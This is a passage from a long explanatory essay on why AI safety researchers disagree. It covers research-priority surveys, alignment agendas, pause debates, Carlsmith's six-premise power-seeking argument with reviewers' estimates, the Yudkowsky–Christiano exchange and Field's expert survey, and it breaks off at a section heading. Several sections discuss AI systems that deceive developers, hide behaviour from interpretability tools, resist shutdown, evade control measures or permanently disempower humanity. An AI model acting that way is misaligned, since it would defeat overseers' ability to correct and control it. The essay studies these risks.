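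Other evidence suggests a similar order. Respondents to AE Studio's survey were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). They were less enthusiastic about adjusting present-day models, less still about using AI to solve the alignment problem, and least about theory. The 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024 most often chose interpretability, evaluations and research on governance.

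This agreement may reflect researchers' incentives as much as what works. Berg and colleagues suspect that people favour evaluations and interpretability because they bring tangible and prestigious results quickly. They admit that AE Studio's own approaches would fall into the unpopular theory category, which gives them a reason to discount the majority view, but their suspicion is plausible. If they are right, researchers would keep favouring the same approaches in further surveys, whether or not those were the best.

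### What alignment is supposed to achieve

Researchers also have different goals in mind when they recommend work on alignment. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, June 2026) asked EA Forum readers about several open disputes. One reader, Dawn Drescher, pointed out that people interested in the theory of agency mean something very sophisticated by "alignment", while others just mean an AI that behaves roughly as a well-intentioned person would. Drescher thought the sophisticated version would be good but very hard to achieve, and that the simpler one might be dangerous. Two people could therefore agree that alignment is the priority but want different systems built.

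The polls came from CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. For a second round, it asked 14 researchers to rate 14 statements privately, from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). It then polled forum readers on those statements and one more, and they cast 1,444 votes.

The panel and the readers were furthest apart on the statement that, at the margin, work on *s-risks* from AI (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) matters more than work on existential risks. The readers' average was −1.2 and the panel's was +1.2. The panel was also divided. Its answers had a standard deviation of 3.2, about the same as if they had been spread evenly over the whole scale.

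Howie Lempel, a forum user, objected that the panel was unrepresentative. By his count, about five of the 14 members worked mainly on animal welfare or the sentience of digital minds, another focused on astronomical suffering, and at least one more was unusually concerned with suffering. He doubted anyone would say that close to half of core alignment researchers work on such subjects. CaML accepted the criticism. The panel's support for s-risk work is therefore almost no evidence of what alignment researchers think. The readers were also self-selected, although CaML had also advertised the polls on LessWrong and through Scott Alexander's blog.

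Readers disagreed most about whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. Their comments suggest that they judged neglect by different standards. Some thought the subject was neglected because far more animals than humans may suffer, while others thought it got plenty of attention compared with how much most people care about it. Both claims could be true, but the poll treated them as opposite answers.

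Another reader complained that the questions were too vague to answer. This reader's answers could have run from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on how CaML defined terms such as "post-AGI". CaML replied that more precise questions might put people off taking part. It also acknowledged that a vote in the middle of the scale could come from someone with a considered view or from someone with no idea.

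The most popular statement, with which 89 per cent of readers agreed, was that alignment should promote compassion in AI systems as well as traits such as honesty. Few gave reasons. One who disagreed said that compassion was ill defined and that some versions of it were much more paternalistic than others. Agreement with the general statement does not settle which version AI systems should have.

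### What each agenda takes for granted

Arb Research has published a yearly review of technical safety work since 2023. The 2025 edition sorts about 800 links into some 70 research agendas and, for most agendas, gives a "theory of change", an account of how the work would lead to safer AI. Its compilers call the review shallow because they spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of them. It is still useful for comparing the agendas' assumptions.

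| Agenda | What researchers do | What must be true for it to help | An objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust a model's outputs until it behaves well | Dangers appear gradually, and models learn roughly human concepts | Good behaviour in training may hide bad aims |
| Reverse engineering | Work out which computations a model's parts perform | People can understand a network's inner structure | There may be no understandable structure to find |
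| Deception evaluations | Set up situations in which a model might lie or hide its abilities | Behaviour in a test predicts behaviour elsewhere | The tests are contrived, and researchers read human traits into models |
| Control | Get useful work from models that may be hostile, while preventing sabotage | Safeguards hold against a model that tries to get round them | A commenter on Brazilek and colleagues' polls called it a waste of time, since AI needs good values |
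| Guaranteed-safe AI | Have AI produce outputs that provably meet a formal specification | Someone can write down what "safe" means and model the world well enough | Formal proof may be too hard |
| Agent foundations | Study agency, goals and decisions mathematically | Results about agents in general apply to the systems that companies build | Earlier theory-only projects achieved little |

Iterative alignment is by far the largest agenda. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 people work on it full time, mostly at AI companies, and lists about a dozen assumptions behind it. These include that models can't easily deceive people without practice, and that training a model to do what people want also stops it from doing what they don't want. Researchers who accept these assumptions will see each better-behaved chatbot as progress, while those who reject even one may think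 it shows only that companies have become better at producing good behaviour in situations they can check.

Some agendas exist because their supporters think another one will fail. One group tries to prove that a safety process would work given unlimited data and computing power, because it thinks formally verifying a whole system may be too difficult. Direct criticism in print is less common. *Methodology*, which explains how the compilers worked, describes technical critiques as "somewhat rare", though it adds that their search probably missed many. A newcomer can read a long description of an agenda without learning that many other researchers consider it hopeless.

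The agendas also cover some problems more than others. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts 24 agendas that could help with the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six that address *corrigibility*, which means getting an AI system to accept shutdown or correction when either would interfere with its goals. These counts are the compilers' best guesses and do not measure the effort behind each agenda. Still, a researcher who thinks corrigibility is the central problem could reasonably conclude from this list that most of the field is working on something else.

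### Interpretability as progress and as distraction

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network, much as a programmer might reconstruct the source code of a finished program. Six experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* favoured it, more than any other research direction, but two argued against it.

Evan Hubinger made the strongest claim for interpretability. He thought deception was the main thing to look for in an AI system, and that only interpretability could rule it out. He argued that researchers can search for deception in other ways but have little idea whether a change to the search makes them more or less likely to find a deceptive model. Neel Nanda was more cautious and called the work "big if true", since networks may turn out to have no structure that people can understand.

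Ajeya Cotra thought the field was putting too much effort into interpretability compared with *black-box evaluations*, which test a model's behaviour without looking inside it. She said these tests already worked and could provide perhaps 85 per cent of what researchers need. She thought interpretability might one day provide all of it, but researchers were making no progress and she doubted there was time to wait. She and Hubinger disagree partly about how much time is left and partly about whether a catastrophe would come from the 15 per cent that the tests miss.

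The ratings collected by O'Brien and colleagues a year later show a split within interpretability. Seven people rated the importance of *feature and circuit analysis*, the detailed study of which parts of a network do what. Their average was 3.43, close to the neutral answer of 3, but the published variance shows that nobody gave that answer. Four or five raters must have given 4 or 5, and the rest 1 or 2. Validating interpretability methods and applying them to real problems ranked much higher, at 13th out of 76, and was among the five areas on which raters agreed most.

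Some researchers have moved in this practical direction. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes an agenda that uses simple tools to look for hidden goals and other specific dangers without trying to reverse-engineer the whole model. It lists Nanda among those associated with the work. Someone who shares Hubinger's view would welcome these tools but think they cannot provide the assurance that made interpretability worth pursuing, while someone on Cotra's side would think the field should have been building them all along.

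The tools also might not work on a model that was trying to defeat them. In the 2026 polls, 84 per cent of forum readers agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools. CaML's panel was almost evenly divided. One panellist thought a model could hide from the tools only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave it a large say in training, for example in training its successor. If the readers are right, interpretability is least reliable in the case for which Hubinger considered it essential. The poll measured opinion, though, and most of these readers have probably never tried to build such a tool.

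### Theory as groundwork and as distraction

Critics of interpretability worry that it will not be finished in time, while critics of agent foundations, the mathematical study of agency, doubt that it would be useful even if researchers finished it.

Its supporters reason that a superintelligent system might rewrite itself, and that nobody can test in advance how it would then behave. They want to define alignment for any agent, whether a brain or a computer program, and prove which designs cannot stay aligned. They hope this will eventually help them design a system that stays safe as it changes itself. On this view, a detailed map of a present-day language model may describe the wrong kind of system. Arb Research lists one small agenda based on the same worry, that today's tools for inspecting and steering networks may not carry over if future AI runs on very different hardware.

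In *Big Picture AI Safety*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso said that theory-only projects had not worked well in the past and that he expected the current ones to fare no better. Two interviewees criticised MIRI for relying on idealised models of agents. Hubinger defended MIRI's early work, saying that when it did much of this research there were no highly capable general models to experiment on. But he thought that had changed, and that the best work was now all empirical.

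The surveys probably exaggerate the size of the critics' majority. None of MIRI's staff took part in the interviews. The interviewer had approached several, but nobody was available, and he considered their absence a particular problem because so many respondents criticised the institute. None of AE Studio's respondents named MIRI as their employer either.

O'Brien and colleagues found that theory scored low, with theories of how neural networks learn scoring lowest. Two subjects from agent foundations scored slightly higher than feature and circuit analysis, which scored 10.86. Decision theory scored 11.84, and embedded agency, which studies agents that are part of the world they reason about, scored 10.96. About ten people rated each theoretical subject and seven rated feature and circuit analysis, so these differences mean little, but they don't support the idea that experts see reverse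 engineering as clearly more promising than theory.

Someone who expects current methods to fail would not change their mind because of these votes. Michael Dickens wrote in response to Brazilek and colleagues that he did not expect any current approach to alignment to work, and that a successful one would look completely different, so rapid progress on a popular method would not reassure him. A weakness of this position is that if no current method is on the right path, it is hard to say what result would show that a theorist is any closer to one that works.

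### Halt, slow down or continue

All of these agendas take time, and researchers disagree about whether to demand more time. Some want to halt the development of more powerful AI, some want to slow it down, and others would let companies continue as long as they add safeguards. About two-thirds of AE Studio's respondents supported pausing or slowing development, but they may want very different things, from an indefinite worldwide halt to a few extra months of testing.

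Opinion in *Big Picture AI Safety* was more mixed. Three of the 17 experts argued for slowing AI development in some way. When discussing the field's mistakes, three named campaigning for a pause. These were the views of a small group in 2023 and early 2024, but their arguments still cover most of the debate.

Ben Cottier favoured buying time because he was not optimistic about finding a good alignment strategy soon. He thought researchers would eventually find a safe way to build AGI, but only if they could try enough approaches. Nora Belrose thought a pause would backfire in three ways. Safety research would get worse because researchers would have to test their ideas on weak models. AI would be more likely to advance abruptly once the pause ended. And research on more powerful systems would move to places with looser rules.

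How strong these objections are depends on the policy. The first is serious for a long halt, but much less so for a slowdown in which new models still appear. The third depends on enforcement, where Cottier partly agreed with her. He conceded that regulation might slow careful countries and leave reckless ones ahead, and he wanted research on how an international watchdog could detect someone training a large model.

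Alex Turner opposed a pause for a different reason. He would have preferred AI to advance more slowly, but he saw the proposals as a panicked response to technical scenarios he considered baseless. Better enforcement might persuade someone who shares Belrose's worry about looser rules elsewhere, but it would not persuade Turner, because he objects to the account of the danger.

People who accept the danger also disagree about whether AI companies' safeguards are enough. Several have adopted *responsible scaling policies*, in which they promise stronger precautions as their models become more capable. Hubinger criticised the safety company Conjecture for opposing these policies as too weak. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, did not want to rely on companies' voluntary efforts at all. She wanted the public to press for regulation, including emergency powers for governments to shut down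 the data centres behind a dangerous model.

Concern about safety played some part in the founding of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, yet five of the 17 experts thought the companies' existence was probably bad, since it may have sped up the race. Jamie Bernardi saw one possible benefit from OpenAI, which had made the public and policymakers pay attention by releasing ChatGPT widely.

Safety research can also speed AI up, because understanding a system better often makes it easier to improve. Berg and colleagues found that most of their respondents rejected the idea that researchers should avoid alignment work with some chance of advancing AI's capabilities, though they thought their colleagues would be much stricter. Berg and colleagues suggest that researchers think AI is advancing so fast that their own contribution hardly matters. Cotra gave a different reason, comparing AI developers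 to drivers in fog, heading for a cliff with piles of gold along the way. Clearing the fog lets them drive faster, but she thought it was worth doing if they would otherwise go over the edge. One expert in the 2025 priorities survey still warned that the top-ranked area, forecasting new abilities, could help developers build more capable systems and so cancel out its benefit to safety.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt, whereas Amodei called in September 2026 for a global slowdown. Much of the argument is now about who would have to slow down together. Sanders has called for a treaty with China, while Bannon plans to cut China off. Paolo Bova gave a reason to prefer an agreement in a comment on Brazilek and colleagues' polls. In many theoretical models of an AI race, he wrote, rivals cut corners on safety even when they would bear much of the resulting risk themselves, and they may come into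 open conflict if they feel threatened. A country that slows down alone could then lose its lead without making the others any more careful. Bova thought governments could instead agree on ways to check one another's compliance.

Even if a limit is agreed, people might not obey it. David Krueger, another of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, compared AI laws to speed limits, which most drivers break to some extent because everyone expects it. He thought the incentives to use AI for more and more things would be very strong, so a law would work only if people also regarded breaking it as unacceptable.

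## Which premises the disagreement turns on

Two well-informed people can agree about most of the steps that would lead to an AI catastrophe and still give probabilities that differ tenfold. Each estimate combines several judgements, such as whether companies could control a very capable system and whether governments would react in time. When people multiply the probabilities they assign to these steps, small differences between their judgements compound.

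### Carlsmith's argument

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, broke what he saw as the core argument for concern into six premises and gave each a probability. The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering and political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

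Such a system could be dangerous because power helps with almost any goal. If its goal differed from the one its developers intended, it would have a reason to acquire money, computers or influence and to stop people from taking them away. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the premises above are true | Chance that all premises so far are true |
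|---|---|---|
| **Timelines:** it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| **Incentives:** there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| **Alignment difficulty:** it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| **High-impact failures:** some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
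| **Disempowerment:** this permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| **Catastrophe:** the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises have come true. The 40 per cent for disempowerment, for example, assumes that misaligned systems have already done about six times as much damage as Hurricane Katrina. Multiplied together, the probabilities came to about 5 per cent, and by May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

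Small disagreements about each premise can produce a large disagreement about the overall risk. If one reader is ten percentage points more pessimistic than Carlsmith about every premise except the last, and another is ten points more optimistic, the pessimist's overall estimate is 12 per cent, almost seven times the optimist's 1.8 per cent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values of his own, his overall estimate ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He admitted that his best guess varied between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood and the considerations on his mind.

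AI has advanced a great deal since 2021, but the advances bear most directly on the premises about timelines and incentives. Someone who now considered both certain and kept Carlsmith's original numbers for the rest would arrive at about 10 per cent. To reach 50 per cent or 1 per cent from there, they would have to disagree with him about whether people can control such systems or recover when control fails.

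### Where the reviewers parted from him

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people for reviews, which Carlsmith collected in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Open Philanthropy later paid the company Good Judgment to put similar questions to 21 *superforecasters*, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. The table shows some of the answers as percentages.

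| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
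| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Some totals differ from the product of the probabilities in their row because reviewers could give an overall estimate without multiplying, and because the superforecasters' medians come from different people for different premises.

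Aschenbrenner gave the same estimates as Carlsmith for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, but his overall estimate was a tenth of Carlsmith's. He expected APS systems to arrive later. He also thought that a world with many competing AI systems could usually correct the ones that misbehaved, and offered China as an example of a powerful agent with bad aims that competition keeps in check. If correction failed, he thought the AI systems' values would probably be only slightly wrong, and might be better than ours. Lifland agreed with Carlsmith on timelines and on catastrophe, but his overall estimate was six times Carlsmith's.

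Thorstad's total is tiny mostly because of two estimates. He gave alignment difficulty 0.1 per cent because he wanted a stronger positive argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he gave disempowerment 0.5 per cent because he doubted that they could disempower humanity for good. If he had used Carlsmith's 40 per cent for both, his total would have been 0.7 per cent.

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. They thought it more likely that companies would be able to build APS systems, would want to, and would find them hard to align. But they were less pessimistic about what would happen next, giving only a 5 per cent chance that failures causing a trillion dollars of damage would grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity, compared with Carlsmith's 40 per cent and Kokotajlo's 95.

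Much of that gap concerns *warning shots*, early failures serious enough to alarm people but small enough to survive. Carlsmith expected a good number of them, followed by recalls, laws and perhaps international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. Kokotajlo saw many ways suitable warnings might never come. Nate Soares of MIRI thought a system could do great damage and still be stoppable only if its abilities fell within a narrow range, and that people would respond badly even if warned. Someone who regards the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as warning shots still has to decide whether the companies and governments have responded well enough.

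Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so they are not a representative sample of any group. A reader of the reviews noticed that few of them were mainstream machine-learning researchers. Carlsmith had a similar worry about himself, since most of the people he discussed AI risk with were friends and colleagues who already took it seriously.

### The objection to multiplying many steps

Yudkowsky thinks this kind of estimate commits what he calls the *multiple stage fallacy*. People are reluctant to call any single stage of an argument nearly certain, so anyone who splits an event into enough stages can make it look improbable. Ten stages at 80 per cent each multiply to about 11 per cent, even if most of them should have been close to 100.

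People may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. A forecaster who estimates the chance of disempowerment may picture today's governments reacting competently. But the earlier premises already assume that governments have let misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage, which is evidence that they are bad at controlling such systems.

Soares made the objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, where he praised the report but called 5 per cent much too low. He thought the argument was the wrong way round, since many things have to go right for humanity to survive. He merged most of the premises and gave 85 per cent for timelines, 95 per cent for alignment difficulty and 95 per cent for a catastrophe if companies then deploy misaligned systems. The product is 77 per cent, which he treated as a minimum. Lifland made the related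 argument that avoiding a catastrophe until 2070 is not enough unless humanity also reaches a state in which one is very unlikely.

Carlsmith discussed these biases in the report. He replied that an argument with few premises can hide conditions that a longer one would make explicit, and that some events do require many things to happen. He also rewrote his argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is a weak test, as he partly admits, because he had grown used to his earlier numbers. He accepted that his total was a lower bound, since AI systems could seize power in ways that the six premises leave out. He was inclined to add a percentage point or two to account for those.

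The other reviewers' answers are a better check on the size of the bias. Garfinkel was surprised that his numbers multiplied to only 0.4 per cent and said he would have guessed nearer to 2 per cent. Kokotajlo's multiply to 44 per cent, but he put the risk at 65 per cent, partly because of this objection. The method may therefore have lowered Garfinkel's answer about fivefold and Kokotajlo's by a third. That is a large distortion for anyone who wants to use the totals, but it can't explain why Garfinkel and Soares disagree, because Soares's figure is nearly forty times even Garfinkel's guess of about 2 per cent.

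### Definitions, facts, causes and values

People arguing over the same list of premises may be answering different kinds of question. Researchers at the business school INSEAD analysed arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast and sorted the premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Carlsmith's exchanges with his reviewers contain examples of each.

In the comments on the reviews, Garfinkel and Kokotajlo disagreed about what "planning" means, using DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example. The full program simulates how a game might continue before it picks a move. Without this simulation, its neural network picks a move in a single pass. Garfinkel thought that only the full program planned, since extra time improves its choice. Kokotajlo replied that a large enough network, trained for long enough, would learn to do something like the simulation internally.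 Carlsmith then said that his idea of planning was close to the looser of two senses that Garfinkel had distinguished. He and Garfinkel had therefore been assigning probabilities to somewhat different claims.

Kokotajlo and Carlsmith both expected language models to keep improving, at least for a while, as developers made them larger, though they had at first thought they might disagree about this. They disagreed about what the improvement would lead to. Kokotajlo thought it would probably produce APS systems, while Carlsmith thought it might produce systems that were superb at predicting text and answering multiple-choice tests but were not strategic agents. Carlsmith put the chance of APS systems by 2030 at 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo put it at 50. Better data on the trend in test scores could not have settled this disagreement, because they already agreed on the trend.

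The catastrophe premise is largely moral. Carlsmith did not assume that people have a right to rule over AI systems for ever, and he thought that sharing power with conscious, cooperative ones might eventually be right. He objected to systems that force the change on people who never chose it. The superforecasters' median for this premise was 40 per cent, compared with Carlsmith's 95. Substituting their figure lowers his total from 5.1 to 2.2 per cent without changing what he expects to happen.

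Dividing some of the causal premises further can make them easier to test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) adapts Carlsmith's argument and treats situational awareness as a separate precondition. A system is situationally aware if it knows that it is an AI system and can tell whether it is in training or in use. Developers can test present-day models for this, but no one can test permanent disempowerment by experiment.

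### Yudkowsky's list and Christiano's answer

In June 2022 Yudkowsky posted "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" on LessWrong, a long list of reasons he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a later version with a new introduction. Two weeks after the original, Paul Christiano replied with his own list, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), which accepts so much of Yudkowsky's case that most outsiders would place the two in the same camp.

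Christiano agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He agrees that such systems could exist soon, that researchers may not reach a consensus on the danger before it is acute, and that many projects meant to help with alignment avoid its main difficulties. He also thinks it would be very hard to get the whole world to decide not to build powerful AI.

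Yudkowsky says he would accept an AI able to do the job he has in mind if it had a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for a proof of safety or an exact match with human values. He thinks researchers are nowhere near meeting even this standard, so the argument is not about how safe an AI must be.

**The speed of takeoff.** *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky points to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, and sees no reason why more general systems should improve slowly enough for people to react. Christiano also expects takeoff to be fast by ordinary standards. He thinks the world will become unrecognisable within years, possibly months, of AI's first large effects.

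Yudkowsky describes a system that designs microscopic machines and uses them to kill everyone at once. Christiano thinks that before any system could do this, less capable ones would have transformed research or caused simpler disasters. He argues that a system could not easily hide its abilities until it was ready to attack, because developers keep training AI to do impressive things, and this training weeds out systems that hold back. He also expects no sudden jump from weak systems to dangerous ones, because developers would keep training a system as its abilities grew.

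**Learning from failures.** Yudkowsky and Christiano both think people must succeed on the first *critical* try, meaning the first time a misaligned system would be able to kill everyone. Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of conflating this with the much stronger claim that experiments before that point teach little about alignment. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal by deliberately producing small-scale alignment failures and studying them.

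MIRI's version of the list allows for this only if researchers can predict every serious problem that will appear later, reproduce all of them early, and find solutions that still work on far more capable systems. Yudkowsky gives the example of deception, where a system may start to look more aligned than it is in order to mislead its developers. He guesses that about half of the problems will first appear only after deception does. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance too. He argues that if they fail to solve it, the later problems make no difference to humanity's chances, and if they succeed, they can observe the later problems as they arise.

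Engineers usually have to fix a failure before they can sell a product, but Christiano expects companies to be able to build valuable AI without solving alignment. He worries that nothing would then force them to use what researchers have learned. He concludes that experiments make the scientific problem far more manageable than Yudkowsky believes, but that the institutional problem remains very hard.

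**Help from AI.** Yudkowsky argues that a safe but weak system does not help, because another company will soon build a dangerous one. A useful system would have to perform what he calls a *pivotal* act, one powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous system. His example is destroying all the specialised chips that AI runs on. He does not recommend this, but uses it to show how much power the task would take. He thinks any system that powerful would itself be dangerous.

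Christiano thinks that no single act has to save the world, because AI systems could reduce the risk bit by bit by speeding up alignment research or giving convincing demonstrations of the danger. He expects them to be good at such work before they can overpower anyone. He argues that by the time they can double the pace of AI research in general, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. Yudkowsky doubts that people could tell whether an AI's ideas about alignment were sound. Christiano replies that checking an answer is much easier than finding it in almost every field of research. His reply is strong for mathematical proofs but weaker for alignment, which CeSIA describes as a field where researchers have no accepted test of whether a proposal works.

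These differences lead to different advice. If Yudkowsky's premises are right, most current safety research is a distraction, because it studies systems too weak to show the problems that matter. If Christiano's are right, researchers should experiment on the systems they have, use AI to help, and try to influence government policy by ordinary means. He also thinks it is dangerous for an AI company to plan a pivotal act, since governments would rightly see the power to carry one out as a threat to their existence.

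Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree partly about what should count as evidence. Yudkowsky compares AI training to natural selection, which produced humans whose aims diverge from reproduction. Christiano prefers the analogy of animal breeding, where people choose the traits they want. He thinks humans bred for friendliness would probably be friendly across the present range of human abilities, though the method might well fail far beyond it. Neither analogy shows how a neural network will turn out. Christiano also says Yudkowsky is far more confident than his arguments justify. He argues that if Yudkowsky's intuitions are as well tested as Yudkowsky believes, they should yield better predictions than other people's, and he offers to compare forecasts. The two had already recorded their forecasts of when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

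A reader who reviewed the exchange grouped the disagreements under takeoff speed, attitudes to alignment work on current methods, and "the metadebate" about which arguments deserve consideration. Another reader thought that most people working on the problem held views closer to Christiano's.

### The argument since 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares took the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone will die. They reason that developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so they cannot choose what goals the systems end up with. This argument is conditional, so a reader could accept all of it and still think that superintelligence is a century away.

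Between Yudkowsky's list and the book, the proposed remedy changed more than the account of the danger. The list treated an agreement not to build AGI as only a delay unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped worldwide. The book calls for governments to impose something close to that halt.

*AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published the same year, rejects Yudkowsky and Christiano's shared premise that advanced AI will transform the world within a few years at most. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and getting organisations to adopt them. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity, because organisations change slowly and have good reasons for caution where mistakes could kill people. They also doubt that greater intelligence would by itself give a system power over people,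 and they expect familiar safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access to keep people in control. Of the premises on Carlsmith's list, they mainly dispute those about high-impact failures and disempowerment.

Slow adoption of AI is reassuring only if the danger comes from its use in hospitals, banks and armies. Christiano thought that a world in which AI works only in research and development was probably less than a year away from one in which AI controls everything. Anyone who agrees with him will take little comfort from evidence that most businesses are slow to use new tools.

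Narayanan and Kapoor later found some common ground with their most prominent opponents. In 2025 they published a joint statement with people who had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years and soon surpass people. Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of Carlsmith's more pessimistic reviewers, helped write the scenario. The two sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until systems like those in the scenario existed, and that such systems would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed them soon. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI companies should be more open about their work.

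The statement does not settle their disagreement over how soon such systems will arrive. Timing matters more than Carlsmith's table suggests. In the table, certainty about timelines raises the total only from 5 to 8 per cent, but an early and rapid arrival would also affect the later premises, because governments and companies would have less time to learn from failures and correct them.

### What a wider group of experts believes

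Unlike most AI experts, the people in these exchanges had studied the arguments closely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training, published papers or work experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS conference authors, and about 10 per cent responded. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had drawn the statements from 42 interviews in which AI researchers explained their objections to arguments about AI risk.

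The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a *controllable tool* tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw it as an *uncontrollable agent* tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted technical researchers to worry about catastrophe.

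These clusters are looser than their names suggest. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is weak. Some people also held views from both clusters. 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 per cent agreed with both statements.

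Safety researchers and academics differed most on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, with average agreement of 1.57 among safety researchers and 3.27 among academics. The gap was almost as wide on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI (1.29 against 2.93). Safety researchers also agreed much more strongly that existing methods can produce AGI (3.57 against 2.40). The groups were closer on whether advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control (3.71 against 3.35). Many academics who think the risks are overstated seem to accept that AI may resist being switched off, but doubt it would succeed. The superforecasters' low figure for disempowerment reflects a similar view.

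However, the averages for safety researchers are based on very few people. Safety researchers made up only about 9 per cent of the sample, and apparently only seven of them rated the statements, since all nine of their averages are whole numbers divided by seven. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, to which Field belonged.

Field also found that many experts hardly knew the vocabulary of AI safety. A third had either never heard of the alignment problem or had heard of it but knew nothing more. 63 per cent knew that little about instrumental convergence, on which Carlsmith's argument depends. The abstract puts the share who had heard of instrumental convergence at only 21 per cent, which cannot be right if the other 37 per cent knew at least a little about it. Safety researchers, in turn, were slightly less familiar than the other experts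 with technical concepts from machine learning.

The least worried respondents knew the fewest safety concepts, and Field concludes that safety researchers should begin by explaining their basic ideas better. That would help if ignorance causes the lack of concern. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it and learn the terms than people who find the first arguments weak. *Coherent extrapolated volition*, one of the four concepts tested, is Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. An expert could have a well-informed view of the dangers without having heard of it.

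Field's survey included an experiment on whether reading an argument changes people's minds. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages. Stuart Russell's passage summarised the fear of misaligned AI; Russell is known for a leading AI textbook he wrote. Bill Joy's was mainly a warning about other technologies, and Aschenbrenner's described a vivid scenario set in the near future. The fourth was a *Wired* article about preventing the misuse of AI, which served as a baseline because it did not mention AGI or extinction.

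About 28 of the 111 respondents read each passage, too few to detect anything but large differences. The passages differed in author, tone and subject as well as in argument. If Russell's readers became more worried than *Wired*'s readers, they might have accepted one of his premises, or simply trusted him because he wrote a famous textbook.

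## Why debate and new evidence seldom bring agreement

Field's respondents read one passage each, which is a weak test of whether argument changes minds about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run two much longer tests. In both, people who disagreed about AI risk argued for weeks or months and finished almost as far apart as they started, a result that a well-known theorem seems to rule out.

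### When disagreement should disappear

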